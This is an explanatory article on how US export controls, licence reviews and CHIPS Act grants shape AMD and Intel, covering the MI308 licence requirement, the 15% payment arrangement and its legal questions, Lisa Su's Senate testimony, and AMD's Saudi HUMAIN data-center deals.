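# AMD and Intel Chief Executives on Export Controls, CHIPS Grants and Washington

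## Three chief executives and the government powers they face

AMD and Intel are American companies that sell processors for personal computers and data centers. Since 2022 the US government has limited where such companies may sell their most powerful chips, above all in China, and has paid companies to build chip factories in the United States. The Commerce Department runs both policies, so it can close a market to AMD and Intel and also give them money. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export rules and decides on licences, regards the subsidies and the restrictions as parts of one policy, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress.

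Lisa Su has run AMD (Advanced Micro Devices) since October 8, 2014, the day AMD (2014) announced her appointment. She spent 13 years at IBM and then worked at the chipmaker Freescale before joining AMD in 2012, according to Women's Power Gap's *AMD*. She has also chaired the board since 2022. AMD had revenue of $34.6 billion in 2025. According to its *Form 10-K/A* (2026), $16.6 billion of that came from its data center business, which sells cloud companies and server makers EPYC processors and Instinct AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. Most of the rest came from PC processors, graphics cards and chips for game consoles.

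Pat Gelsinger became Intel's chief executive in February 2021 and retired from the company and its board on December 1, 2024, as Intel (2024) announced the next day. Two executives shared the job until Lip-Bu Tan took over on March 18, 2025. Tan had sat on Intel's board until August 2024 (Intel, 2025) and had led Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software, from 2009 to 2021, according to Converge Digest's *Intel Names Lip-Bu Tan as CEO to Drive Turnaround Strategy* (2025). Intel mainly sells central processors for PCs and servers, mostly to computer makers and cloud providers. Gelsinger's whole term fell under President Biden and Tan's falls under President Trump, while Su has dealt with both.

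AMD and Intel want different things from Washington because they make their chips differently. AMD is "fabless", meaning it designs chips and pays other firms, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture them. It has no factories for a grant to fund, and gains from factory subsidies only indirectly, when they help TSMC build in Arizona. AMD needs permission to sell its chips abroad. Most of the cost of an accelerator design is sunk before the first sale, so an export licence for a finished chip is worth a lot. A new licence requirement can also leave AMD with stock it may no longer sell to the intended customers, as happened in April 2025 with the MI308, an accelerator it had designed for China.

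Intel makes most of its chips in its own factories and is trying to build up a foundry business to manufacture chips that other companies design. A modern chip factory costs well over $10 billion and earns nothing for years. Intel warned in its *Form 10-K* for 2025 that it might pause or drop its next manufacturing process, Intel 14A, if it could not find a significant outside customer, and it listed the "pursuit of government grants" among its uncertainties. Its case for public money rests on being hard to replace. Intel describes itself as the only company that both develops leading-edge processes and manufactures logic chips on them in volume in the United States. TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona but develops its processes in Taiwan. Intel reported with its 2025 results that its newest process, 18A, had reached high-volume production in Arizona and Oregon. Export rules apply to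 Intel's accelerators too, so its requests to Washington concern both grants and export rules, while AMD's mostly concern export rules.

### How a chip comes under export control

An export licence is permission from the Commerce Department to sell a controlled product to a given country or customer. The department's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of these goods with a technical description of each. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the reason for the control and on the destination, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). A "foreign direct product rule" extends American jurisdiction to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology,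 including AMD's accelerators from Taiwan.

The export controls define restricted AI chips by numerical thresholds. BIS issued the first set on October 7, 2022, and the responsible official explained them in a public briefing, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022). A chip needed a licence for China if it could both perform at least 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia, AMD's much larger rival in accelerators, avoided the requirement with the H800, a version of its H100 with a slower link. Liang Wenfeng, who heads the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has said that the restrictions force Chinese firms to use two to four times the computing power for the same result. *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025) attributes this to training on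 H800s instead of H100s. Even so, the H800 was legal to export and still a good chip for training AI models.

A year later BIS dropped link speed from the test. The October 2023 rule scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. The old mark of 300 at 16 bits equals 4,800 on this scale, and a chip that scores 4,800 or more now needs a licence. The rule also has a density test, which divides the score by the chip's area in square millimeters. A data-center chip that scores only 1,600 still falls under the strictest controls if its density is 5.92 or more. So a chip that scores 4,000 on 600 square millimeters of silicon fails the density test, at about 6.7, even though it is below the main threshold. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said the density test was meant to prevent "chiplet workarounds",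 in which a buyer combines many smaller chips to match one large one.

The same revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), also extended the licence requirement for these chips beyond China and Macau to dozens of other countries, including the Gulf states. For most of the added countries, BIS would presume approval of licence applications unless the buyer had its headquarters or parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

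Officials have a lot of freedom in drawing these lines. The 2018 act lets BIS put a rule into force without first proposing it for public comment, and the October 2022 rule took effect that way. BIS didn't answer the 43 relevant comments it received until the 2023 revision, when it also said it had worked extensively with its technical advisory committees, which include industry members, to revise the thresholds. Chipmakers can therefore give their views on where the line falls, though sometimes only after the first version of a rule has begun to cost them sales.

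The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also require a single company to get a licence by writing to it, without issuing a general rule. People in the trade call this an "is informed" letter because it informs the company that a particular export needs a licence. The current regulations contain several versions of this power. One version, in BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, lets a deputy assistant secretary who sees an unacceptable risk of diversion give the notice orally, with a signed letter to follow within two working days.

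AMD and Nvidia received letters of this kind in late August 2022, about six weeks before the general rule, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The companies said the letters covered AMD's MI250 and MI250X and Nvidia's A100 and H100. One questioner at the October briefing pointed out that the manufacturers who assemble these chips into computers had received no letters, so for some weeks the same chip would have needed a licence if AMD or Nvidia sold it but not if a computer manufacturer did. Kendler replied that BIS could not comment on whether specific letters existed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) asked for the letters on November 1, 2022, received a first batch of 13 three weeks later, and had received no more by January.

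### From application to licence

The exporter applies for the export license, and for an accelerator the exporter is usually the chipmaker. The 2018 act forbids any fee "in connection with" the application. That ban became awkward in August 2025, when Nvidia and AMD reached an understanding to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain licensed sales to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* gives the timetable. Within nine days of registering an application, the bureau (BIS) must approve it, announce that it intends to deny it, return it, ask for more information or refer it to other departments, normally Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that opposes the sale must give its legal reasons, and one that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. If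 the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides. A department that dislikes the decision can appeal to a more senior committee, which votes, then to a board under the commerce secretary, and finally to the president. The whole process should take no more than 90 days.

A review can take longer than 90 days because the clock stops when the applicant agrees to a delay, and it can also stop while officials check on the foreign customer or wait for assurances from another government. A company that badly wants approval has little reason to refuse a delay. If BIS intends to deny the licence, it must notify the company in writing and state what changes, if any, would make it reconsider. This notice can serve as an opening offer, since the company has 20 days to respond and BIS may suspend the clock again while the two sides negotiate changes. Even if approved, a licence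 covers only the products, uses and customers described in the application, may carry conditions, and can be revoked without notice.

How reviewers treat an application depends on the review policy for that chip and destination. Under a "presumption of denial", they deny the application unless the applicant persuades them to approve it. This is not formally a ban, but the Congressional Research Service reports that some lawyers describe it as "effectively barring" exports. Under "case-by-case review", reviewers have no default answer and weigh factors such as the level of the technology, the customer, the company's compliance plan and existing contracts.

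In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved some chips from one license review policy to the other without changing the threshold for control. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gave case-by-case review to exports from the United States to China and Macau of chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed. That score is more than four times the level at which control begins, and BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The exporter must certify, among other things, that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to American users, that they will not delay American orders, and that an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips first. Some of these conditions can be checked with simple arithmetic, but others,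 such as whether a Chinese order has taken factory capacity away from an American one, require considerable judgment from the reviewer.

BIS estimated that the change would bring in about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when officials do not start from a presumption of denial. If that is right, much of the effect of such a presumption is to discourage companies from applying, which a count of rejected applications would miss.

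### How a CHIPS Act grant works

The CHIPS Act, which became law in August 2022, provided $39 billion to subsidize chip manufacturing in the United States. It also created a tax credit, originally 25% of qualifying investment and now 35% for projects that enter service from 2026. Congress fixed the rate of the credit, so a company that qualifies has little to negotiate there, but it has more to negotiate over grants.

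A company applies to the Commerce Department for a grant with construction plans, financial projections and an explanation of why the project needs public money. The department does not use a formula to decide the award. In its first funding notice, in February 2023, it suggested that most grants would cover 5 to 15 percent of a project's capital cost, or $1 billion to $3 billion for a $20 billion factory. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in February 2024 that makers of the most advanced chips had asked for more than $70 billion, while the department planned to spend about $28 billion on them.

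If officials favor a project, the government and the company sign a nonbinding preliminary memorandum of terms that names a sum, the factories and the main conditions. Politicians and companies tend to announce the money at this point as though it were settled. But months of checking follow before the two sides sign a contract for the final award, and in that time the sum can change or the deal can fall through.

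Even after an award is final, the government pays the grant in instalments. The contract ties each one to a milestone, such as a finished building, a working production line or a commitment from a customer. The company generally spends its own money first and collects afterwards. A multibillion-dollar award can therefore remain mostly unpaid for years, and delays at the factory also delay the payments.

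If a company misses a milestone, the government can withhold the instalment. It can also demand back money it has already paid. The act requires full repayment if a recipient knowingly takes part in certain joint research or technology licensing with a "foreign entity of concern", and it restricts recipients from expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. The commerce secretary must also set target dates for starting and finishing each major project, and must recover a growing share of the grant, up to all of it, if the company misses them. The secretary may waive this recovery after finding that the company could not have foreseen or controlled the cause of the delay, and after notifying Congress. A slump in demand for chips might or might not count as such a cause. The two sides can also agree to change the contract, including its milestones, as Intel and the Trump administration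 did in August 2025 when they exchanged the unpaid part of Intel's grant for shares.

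## China export licences and the fifteen percent payment

AMD has adapted its accelerators for China as the American rules changed, and the Commerce Department has repeatedly stopped it from selling the adapted chips. AMD said at the time that the department's August 2022 letter blocked its MI250 but not the older MI100, and that it expected no material effect on its business. Nvidia, which sold far more AI chips in China, warned that its own letter put about $400 million of sales in one quarter at risk.

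In August 2023, after demand for AI chips had risen sharply, Su told investors that AMD would comply fully with the export controls but saw an opportunity to develop an AI chip for Chinese customers. BIS changed the thresholds that October. According to AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the new rule requires the company to get a licence before sending China certain Instinct accelerators and some Versal FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure after purchase. AMD also needs a licence to deliver these chips to a data center in a third country if the customer's ultimate parent is Chinese.

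AMD then made a weaker accelerator for China and asked the Commerce Department for permission to ship it without a licence. Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that officials had refused because they thought the chip was still too powerful, and had told AMD to apply for a licence. AMD instead managed to sell the MI308, which stayed within the export limits at the time.

In April 2025 the government imposed a licence requirement on the MI308 as well. Nvidia, which faced a parallel requirement for its H20, disclosed that the new test was based on how fast a chip exchanges data with its memory and with other chips. The 2023 score measures neither, so a chip could pass the published tests and still need a licence. AMD now warns investors that new products may fail in China, "even those below current licensing thresholds", because BIS could control them anyway.

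Su told analysts on AMD's August 2025 earnings call that the restrictions had "effectively eliminated" MI308 sales to China. The Commerce Department had told AMD in July that it would resume reviewing MI308 licence applications, and AMD had publicly praised the administration for this. But AMD still had no licences it could count on when it reported its results, and it declined to forecast any MI308 sales to China. Its shares fell about 5% in extended trading, according to the Taipei Times (2025). TrendForce reported that Su called the situation fluid in November and said AMD had received some licences, but that the company again left the MI308 out of its forecast.

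### Intel and the Huawei licence

Intel's main concern in China was ordinary processors. China provided 27 percent of its revenue in 2023, and Gelsinger lobbied openly against tighter rules that year. In July he went to Washington with the heads of Nvidia and Qualcomm to meet senior Biden officials. At the Aspen Security Forum the same week, he argued that China took 25 to 30 percent of American chip exports and that a company that lost that much of its market would build fewer factories. The argument was shrewd, because the administration was about to award grants for factories, but it did not prevent the October rule.

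Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, has been on a US trade blacklist since 2019, but the first Trump administration gave Intel a licence to sell it laptop processors. AMD complained in a presentation, reported by Reuters in March 2024, that it had applied for a similar licence in early 2021 and never got an answer. AMD's share of Huawei's laptops fell from 47% in 2020 to 9% in the first half of 2023, with Intel taking the rest.

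On May 7, 2024, the Commerce Department revoked Intel's licence with immediate effect. Republicans in Congress had protested after Huawei launched a laptop with a new Intel processor designed for AI work. Intel told investors the next day that its revenue for the quarter would still fall within the forecast range of $12.5 billion to $13.5 billion, but below the midpoint.

### The MI308 in AMD's accounts

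The April 2025 licence requirement hurt AMD in two ways that press reports sometimes confuse. AMD took a charge of about $800 million for inventory and related costs, because it had built chips and made commitments for customers it could no longer supply. It also lost sales, which it estimated in May 2025 at about $700 million for the second quarter and $1.5 billion for the year. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the $800 million charge as lost second-quarter sales.

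The charge pushed AMD to an operating loss of $134 million for the quarter, on revenue of $7.7 billion, according to figures AMD (2026) restated for comparison a year later. AMD's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 43%, and would have been about 54% without the charge.

AMD (2025) reported no MI308 revenue from China in the third quarter. Sales resumed in the fourth quarter, at about $390 million. According to MarketBeat, Su said in February 2026 that these sales were made under newly approved licences and filled orders from early 2025. They are weak evidence of new Chinese demand because customers had placed the orders before the licence requirement existed.

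AMD reversed part of the earlier charge when it sold chips it had written down. AMD (2026) reported releasing about $360 million in the fourth quarter, which leaves a net charge of $440 million for 2025. The China sales made up 3.8% of the quarter's revenue and about 1.1% of the year's $34.6 billion. A 15% government share of those sales would be $58.5 million.

That sum is trivial for AMD as a whole, but a large part of what it earned on these chips. AMD's reconciliation of its fourth-quarter results attributes $430 million of gross profit to the release and the China sales together. Subtracting the $360 million release leaves about $70 million of profit on the sales, or 18% of their value. If AMD had not yet deducted any payment to the government, a 15% share would take most of this profit. If it had, the margin before the payment was about 33%.

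AMD had good reason to accept the terms. It had already written down the chips, and without a licence they might have brought in little or nothing. AMD would gain by paying $58.5 million to collect $390 million, even if it would never have designed a new product on such terms.

### How the fifteen percent arrangement came about

The Financial Times reported the arrangement on August 10, 2025, and Trump confirmed it the next day. He said he had asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, for 20% and Huang had talked him down to 15%. AMD got the same rate. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said a day later that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and the mechanics.

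Su said at a San Francisco conference on December 4, 2025, that AMD had licences to ship some MI308s to China and was prepared to pay the US government 15% if it shipped them. Cherney and Nellis, reporting for Reuters, called the payment a "tax" but did not quote her using the word. The label matters because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

AMD began shipping within weeks, but it has not reported paying the government. Its fourth-quarter results itemize the MI308 charge, the release and the sales, but no such payment. In its *Form 10-Q* for the first quarter of 2026, AMD wrote that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% of revenue from licensed MI308 sales, and that the government had published no regulation requiring it. AMD treated a demand for money as still possible, warning that "any request" for a percentage could expose it to litigation, raise its costs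 and help competitors that do not have to pay.

This wording makes it unlikely that AMD was paying under a clear written obligation, though it doesn't rule out a payment. AMD could have included $58.5 million in its cost of sales without listing it separately. In the same filing, AMD describes the terms of later licences for the MI325, including a compulsory inspection, but for the MI308 it mentions only what officials said they expected. If the MI308 licences had contained a clause on the 15%, AMD would probably have disclosed it there too.

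### Whether the government may charge for a licence

Article I, Section 9 of the Constitution forbids Congress to put any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, and the Supreme Court has applied this ban strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it struck down a tax on insurance premiums as applied to exported goods and refused to make an exception for taxes that fall equally on domestic trade. A 15% charge on sales to one foreign country looks much more like an export tax than the insurance tax did.

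The government could call the payment a user fee for a service. The Supreme Court has allowed such fees since *Pace v. Burgess* (1876), which upheld a flat charge for stamps on packages of tobacco bound for export. But in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) it unanimously rejected a harbor charge of 0.125% of the value of exported cargo, because cargo value is a poor measure of how much an exporter uses a port. The fifteen percent payment has the same defect, and its rate is 120 times as high. Reviewing an application costs BIS about the same however many chips the customer buys, and a payment of $58.5 million would be nearly a third of the bureau's fiscal 2024 budget of about $191 million.

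Even a genuine user fee would conflict with the Export Control Reform Act's ban on application fees. The government might reply that it charges nothing for the application and only takes a share of later sales. That argument is hard to accept if officials would have refused the licence without a promise to pay.

A better defence is that AMD and Nvidia agreed to pay. On this view, nobody has a right to an export licence, so a company that offers money for one is making a bargain instead of paying a tax. But courts have long held that the government may not use a discretionary benefit to extract something the Constitution forbids it to demand outright. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Supreme Court applied that principle to money demanded in exchange for a land-use permit. No court has settled how far it applies to export licensing, where judges usually defer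 to the president on national security. Consent could still matter, because a company that pays willingly and without protest has a weaker claim to a refund. Su's public statement that AMD was prepared to pay would not help AMD make such a claim.

The government could also argue that the export clause might not protect AMD accelerators shipped straight from Taiwan to China, because the clause covers articles exported "from any State". The ban on licence fees has no such limit.

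The payment could be quite vulnerable in law and still never reach a judge, because someone with standing has to sue. AMD and Nvidia could show a direct injury once they had paid, but they depend on BIS for every future licence, and BIS can revoke the ones they have. A rival that lost a licence because it refused to pay, if one exists, would also have a good claim to standing. Members of Congress and ordinary taxpayers generally cannot sue over a policy just because they consider it unlawful. Shareholders would have to persuade a court to let them sue on the company's behalf over a decision that probably made it money. The 2018 act also exempts export licensing from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency, so a plaintiff would have to rely mainly on the Constitution or argue that BIS had exceeded its powers.

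### The security objection

Critics in both parties objected to the arrangement on national security grounds. Export controls exist to keep dangerous technology from an adversary. They argued that a payment to the Treasury does not reduce any risk that the MI308 would strengthen China's military, and that AMD should not need a licence if the chip is harmless. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, warned against a precedent that gives the government an incentive to grant licences for technology that improves China's AI.

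The administration answered that these chips were safe to sell. Trump called Nvidia's H20 obsolete. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had argued in July that the United States should sell China chips a few steps below its best, so that Chinese developers would stay dependent on American technology. AMD similarly tells its investors that the controls help Chinese chipmakers develop their own products, which reduces the need for AMD's.

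This is a serious argument for granting the licences, and it may be right, but it does not explain the payment. If selling these chips serves American interests by keeping Chinese developers dependent, a 15% charge works against the policy by making the chips more expensive or less profitable. AMD's sales are also too small for the revenue to be a strong justification. Nvidia's sales could bring in far more, but larger sales would also strengthen Moolenaar's concern about incentives.

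### From a payment to a tariff

Four days after Su's remarks, on December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25%. He said the same approach would apply to AMD and Intel. In January 2026 the administration arranged to collect the money through an import tariff rather than a direct charge on exports. That month's BIS rule required chips to be tested in an American laboratory before export, and Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips.

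In February 2026 the government licensed AMD to ship some MI325s to Chinese customers. Because of the compulsory inspection, the chips have to enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, and AMD told investors that it would owe the 25% tariff when they did. The tariff would be $97.5 million on a shipment equal in value to the fourth-quarter MI308 sales, assuming the customs value is the sale price.

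The tariff has a much stronger legal basis than the 15% payment. The Constitution lets Congress tax imports, and Congress has authorized the president to restrict imports that threaten national security. A challenger could still argue that the tariff is in effect an export tax, because the chips enter the United States only because the export licence requires it. That case is harder to win, since a court would have to judge the tariff by its purpose rather than its published terms.

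The tariff did not formally replace the earlier arrangement. AMD's filing for the quarter to March 28, 2026 lists both the expected 15% payment for the MI308 and the tariff for the MI325. The government had not written the 15% expectation into a regulation or, as far as AMD disclosed, withdrawn it.

Even with an American licence, AMD also needs China to let the chips in. Chinese authorities have discouraged companies from buying American AI chips, and in September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology firms to stop ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. AMD wrote in the same filing that it did not yet know whether China would let in any MI325s, and that MI308 sales depended partly on Chinese import rules.

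AMD's forecasts for China have shrunk accordingly. It expected about $100 million of MI308 sales there in the first quarter of 2026, and Su declined to forecast any beyond that because the situation was "very dynamic". On the May earnings call, she said that data center AI revenue had dipped from the previous quarter because China had contributed less, but she gave no figure (AMD 2026). In its third-quarter guidance, AMD did not mention any China sales.

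AMD's revenue has still grown quickly, reaching $13.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in a year (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). Another $390 million from China would have added less than 3% to that quarter's revenue. Su named Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle as the lead customers for AMD's newest accelerators (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). She has much less reason to make concessions for the Chinese market than she had in the summer of 2025, when AMD had just taken an $800 million charge and held a stock of chips made for China.

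The newest restriction affects AMD's customers outside China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS has required licences since November 19, 2026 for advanced AI chips in data centers that provide Chinese companies with significant computing power. The 2023 rule already required AMD to get a licence before selling such chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, but the subsidiary could still rent time on them from a cloud provider in another country. AMD may now need to know who a cloud provider's customers are to tell whether a sale requires a licence.

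## Lisa Su's Senate testimony and AMD's Gulf deals

On May 8, 2025, a few weeks after the MI308 licence requirement took effect, Su testified to the Senate Commerce Committee and argued for easier exports to countries other than China. She appeared alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which runs data centers for AI companies. Su described OpenAI and Microsoft as close partners of AMD. All four witnesses wanted more chips and data centers, and none had come to defend tight export controls.

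In her written statement for the hearing, *Winning the AI Race*, Su (2025) asked for faster construction of data centers and power supplies, open technical standards, more chip manufacturing in the United States, and education and immigration policies to attract AI talent. Finally, she asked for export rules that protect national security while letting American technology spread widely.

On manufacturing, Su said that AMD was among the first companies to make leading-edge chips at TSMC's Arizona plant, and that the country needed much more domestic production. Senator Amy Klobuchar then asked her in writing which parts of the supply chain still needed attention. Su put chip design first and asked for tax incentives and refundable research credits to support it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the official record of the hearing. A credit for chip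 design would pay AMD directly, unlike a factory grant. Su listed advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon into one product, second and training third. She suggested that earlier legislation might have given these areas too little weight.

Su told Senator Andy Kim that the United States had the smartest engineers but needed more of them, including highly skilled immigrants. Her written answers listed shortages ranging from PhD-level AI researchers to packaging technicians, and she supported continued funding for the National Science Foundation, which pays for much university research.

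Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to set standards. Altman replied, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." Su, Smith and Intrator said yes. Su and Altman were closer than these replies suggest. In her written answers, Su wanted industry groups to lead on chip-design standards and NIST to work with companies on security matters such as cybersecurity. Altman wrote that NIST could develop better ways to measure what AI models can do and help reconcile different countries' safety frameworks. His main worry at the hearing was that government would set standards before the industry had worked out good ones.

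Su also agreed with Altman that requiring AI developers to get government approval in advance would be harmful; he called the idea "disastrous". They differed somewhat over DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model had alarmed investors that January. Altman called it "not a huge deal", but Su thought it mattered more because it had shown that engineers short of the best chips could find other ways to make progress.

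### The AI diffusion rule

The main export question at the hearing was what should follow the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips with few limits. About two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained largely shut out. The other countries, some 120 by Smith's count, were in a middle tier with caps on the computing power they could import. Smith complained that this tier included Israel, Poland, Switzerland and India, as well as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

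The default cap for a middle-tier country through 2027 was 790 million points on BIS's chip performance score, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. AMD's newer MI355X scores at least 40,000, so the cap would have covered no more than 20,000 of them. At roughly two kilowatts each, including cooling and networking, they would draw about 40 megawatts. But a company that met strict security standards could apply for a larger allowance, equal to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. That would have covered up to about 125,000 MI355Xs, which would draw about 250 megawatts.

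Smith wanted to drop the caps and keep the security standards. He argued that no country would build critical infrastructure on American chips if it might not be able to buy more. Su welcomed the plan to rescind the rule and asked for a replacement that would be simple to follow and enforce. Altman also welcomed the plan, but he wanted the largest data centers and the training of new models to stay in the United States, with centers abroad mainly running finished models. Su did not propose this division, and AMD sells accelerators for both training and running models.

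On May 13, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and would write a replacement. David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, told the Senate Banking Committee that BIS still had not formally replaced the rule more than a year later (Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*). He thought there were some good reasons to drop the rule, but the Biden administration had folded into it an older restriction on sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Once BIS stopped enforcing the rule, subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia and Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Nvidia's most advanced chips. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued a statement that such sales need a licence.

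Gulf buyers still needed licences under the 2023 rule. In practice, Washington replaced the published caps with approvals that it negotiated buyer by buyer. This allowed large deals but fell far short of the "clear, consistent" rules in Su's written statement.

### Su's case for wide exports

Su accepted that export controls serve a real security purpose, but argued that friendly countries should have easy access to American chips. Buyers who cannot get them will turn to other suppliers, she said, and the most widely used platform attracts developers, who improve it and so attract more users.

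Supporters of tight controls accept the first premise and put more weight on it. Allen, a former Defense Department official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told senators in December 2025 that without the controls, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China. He quoted a Tencent executive who called the shortage of computing hardware the company's most severe problem. Su agreed that some restrictions were necessary but did not say how much security they bought. When Senator Brian Schatz asked her in writing to name the greatest security threat from China's use of AI, she replied that AMD was not in a position to identify or rank such threats. That is a reasonable answer from a chip company, but it means her case for a balance covers the costs of controls in much more detail than the benefits.

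Huawei is a good precedent for the second premise. Smith described how the company, with Chinese subsidies, sold telecom equipment across the developing world until many national networks depended on it. Su argued that rival AI chips, too, "may be less advanced today but will mature over time".

China has few AI chips to sell, which weakens Su's premise. Feith cited estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026 and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. A 500-megawatt project like the one AMD soon announced in Saudi Arabia needs roughly 250,000 accelerators, more than even the high estimate of Huawei's output for the year. Chinese companies also want those chips. Gulf buyers that Washington turned away in 2026 would mostly have had to wait or build less. Su's premise is more convincing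 over five or ten years, if Huawei manages to expand production.

Allen makes a different objection, that China will pursue self-reliance whatever the United States sells it. Yangtze Memory, a Chinese chipmaker, and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work on replacing American technology in 2019, before any significant US controls applied to the company. China also came to dominate solar cells, where the United States had no export controls. This is strong evidence against selling chips to China in the hope that it will stop making its own. It applies less to Saudi Arabia, which has no domestic chip company like Huawei to protect.

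Nvidia is the best evidence for the third premise. Developers have written software for its CUDA platform for almost two decades, and AMD has struggled to win them over. But if Gulf buyers choose the American platform with the most developers, they will choose Nvidia's. AMD therefore has a strong reason to promote open standards, which make it easier for customers to switch suppliers, and Su did so throughout the hearing.

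It is also unclear how much selling American chips leads people to use American AI. Kim asked Altman whether countries that built on American infrastructure would use American applications, and Altman said it probably made this "marginally more likely". A data center in Riyadh can run Chinese models on AMD chips. Feith argues that the United States should judge its success by its share of the whole market, including cloud services, models and applications, because a Chinese company could use American chips to build competing versions of all three.

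Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that friendly buyers can keep China from getting the chips or using them. Su told Cantwell that she meant allies "in the very broadest sense" and that they should get American technology with appropriate controls. Feith wants American companies to win customers around the world and supports a bill that would speed up exports to trusted partners, so he and Su differ mainly over how strict the controls should be.

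### AMD and HUMAIN

AMD had a commercial reason to want a broad definition of allies. On May 13, five days after the hearing, it announced an agreement with HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Trump was in Riyadh that day, and BIS dropped the diffusion rule the same day. AMD and HUMAIN said they would invest up to $10 billion to deploy 500 megawatts of AI computing over five years. HUMAIN would provide the data centers and power, and AMD would provide the chips and software. The companies expected substantial capacity to be running by early 2026.

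The $10 billion was the most the two companies would invest together, not an order for AMD chips. If all of it reached AMD as revenue, that would be $2 billion a year, more than the $1.5 billion in sales AMD expected to lose in China in 2025 and about 12% of its data center revenue that year.

The diffusion rule would not necessarily have blocked a project of this size. If HUMAIN had met a published security standard and qualified for the larger allowance, it could have installed up to half of the 500 megawatts by the end of 2027. Without such a standard, the conditions depended on what Washington negotiated.

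In November 2025, AMD, HUMAIN and the network equipment maker Cisco announced a joint venture to build up to 1 gigawatt of capacity by 2030, starting with 100 megawatts in Saudi Arabia. The venture was due to begin operating in 2026. The companies did not make clear how much of the gigawatt was additional to the 500 megawatts from May, so adding the two figures could overstate the total. In its February 2026 results, AMD still said the companies had "announced plans to form" the venture.

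The Commerce Department approved much less than this. Also in November 2025, it authorized HUMAIN to buy advanced chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, and gave the same allowance to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. At two kilowatts per chip, HUMAIN's allowance comes to about 70 megawatts, or 7% of the planned gigawatt. HUMAIN was also buying from Nvidia as well as AMD. The department said the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish the requirements in detail.

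The first AMD systems went live in the summer of 2026. Cisco (2026) announced on August 31 that infrastructure built on the MI355X was serving HUMAIN customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". The companies plan to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027 and still aim for up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). 李 reported in *AMD、思科联手沙特HUMAIN* that the additional capacity will use AMD's next generation of accelerators and should start to come online in the second half of 2027.

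By late 2026, AMD had delivered a working system of undisclosed size, some months later than it had first suggested. The system is probably well under 70 megawatts, unless the Commerce Department has since approved more chips.

### Keeping the chips from China

Critics of the Gulf deals worried that the chips, or the computing power they provide, would end up with Chinese users. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said in May 2025 that nobody had explained how Saudi Arabia and the UAE would prevent this. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, answered that the chips come in two-ton server racks eight feet tall, so an inspector could visit a data center and count them.

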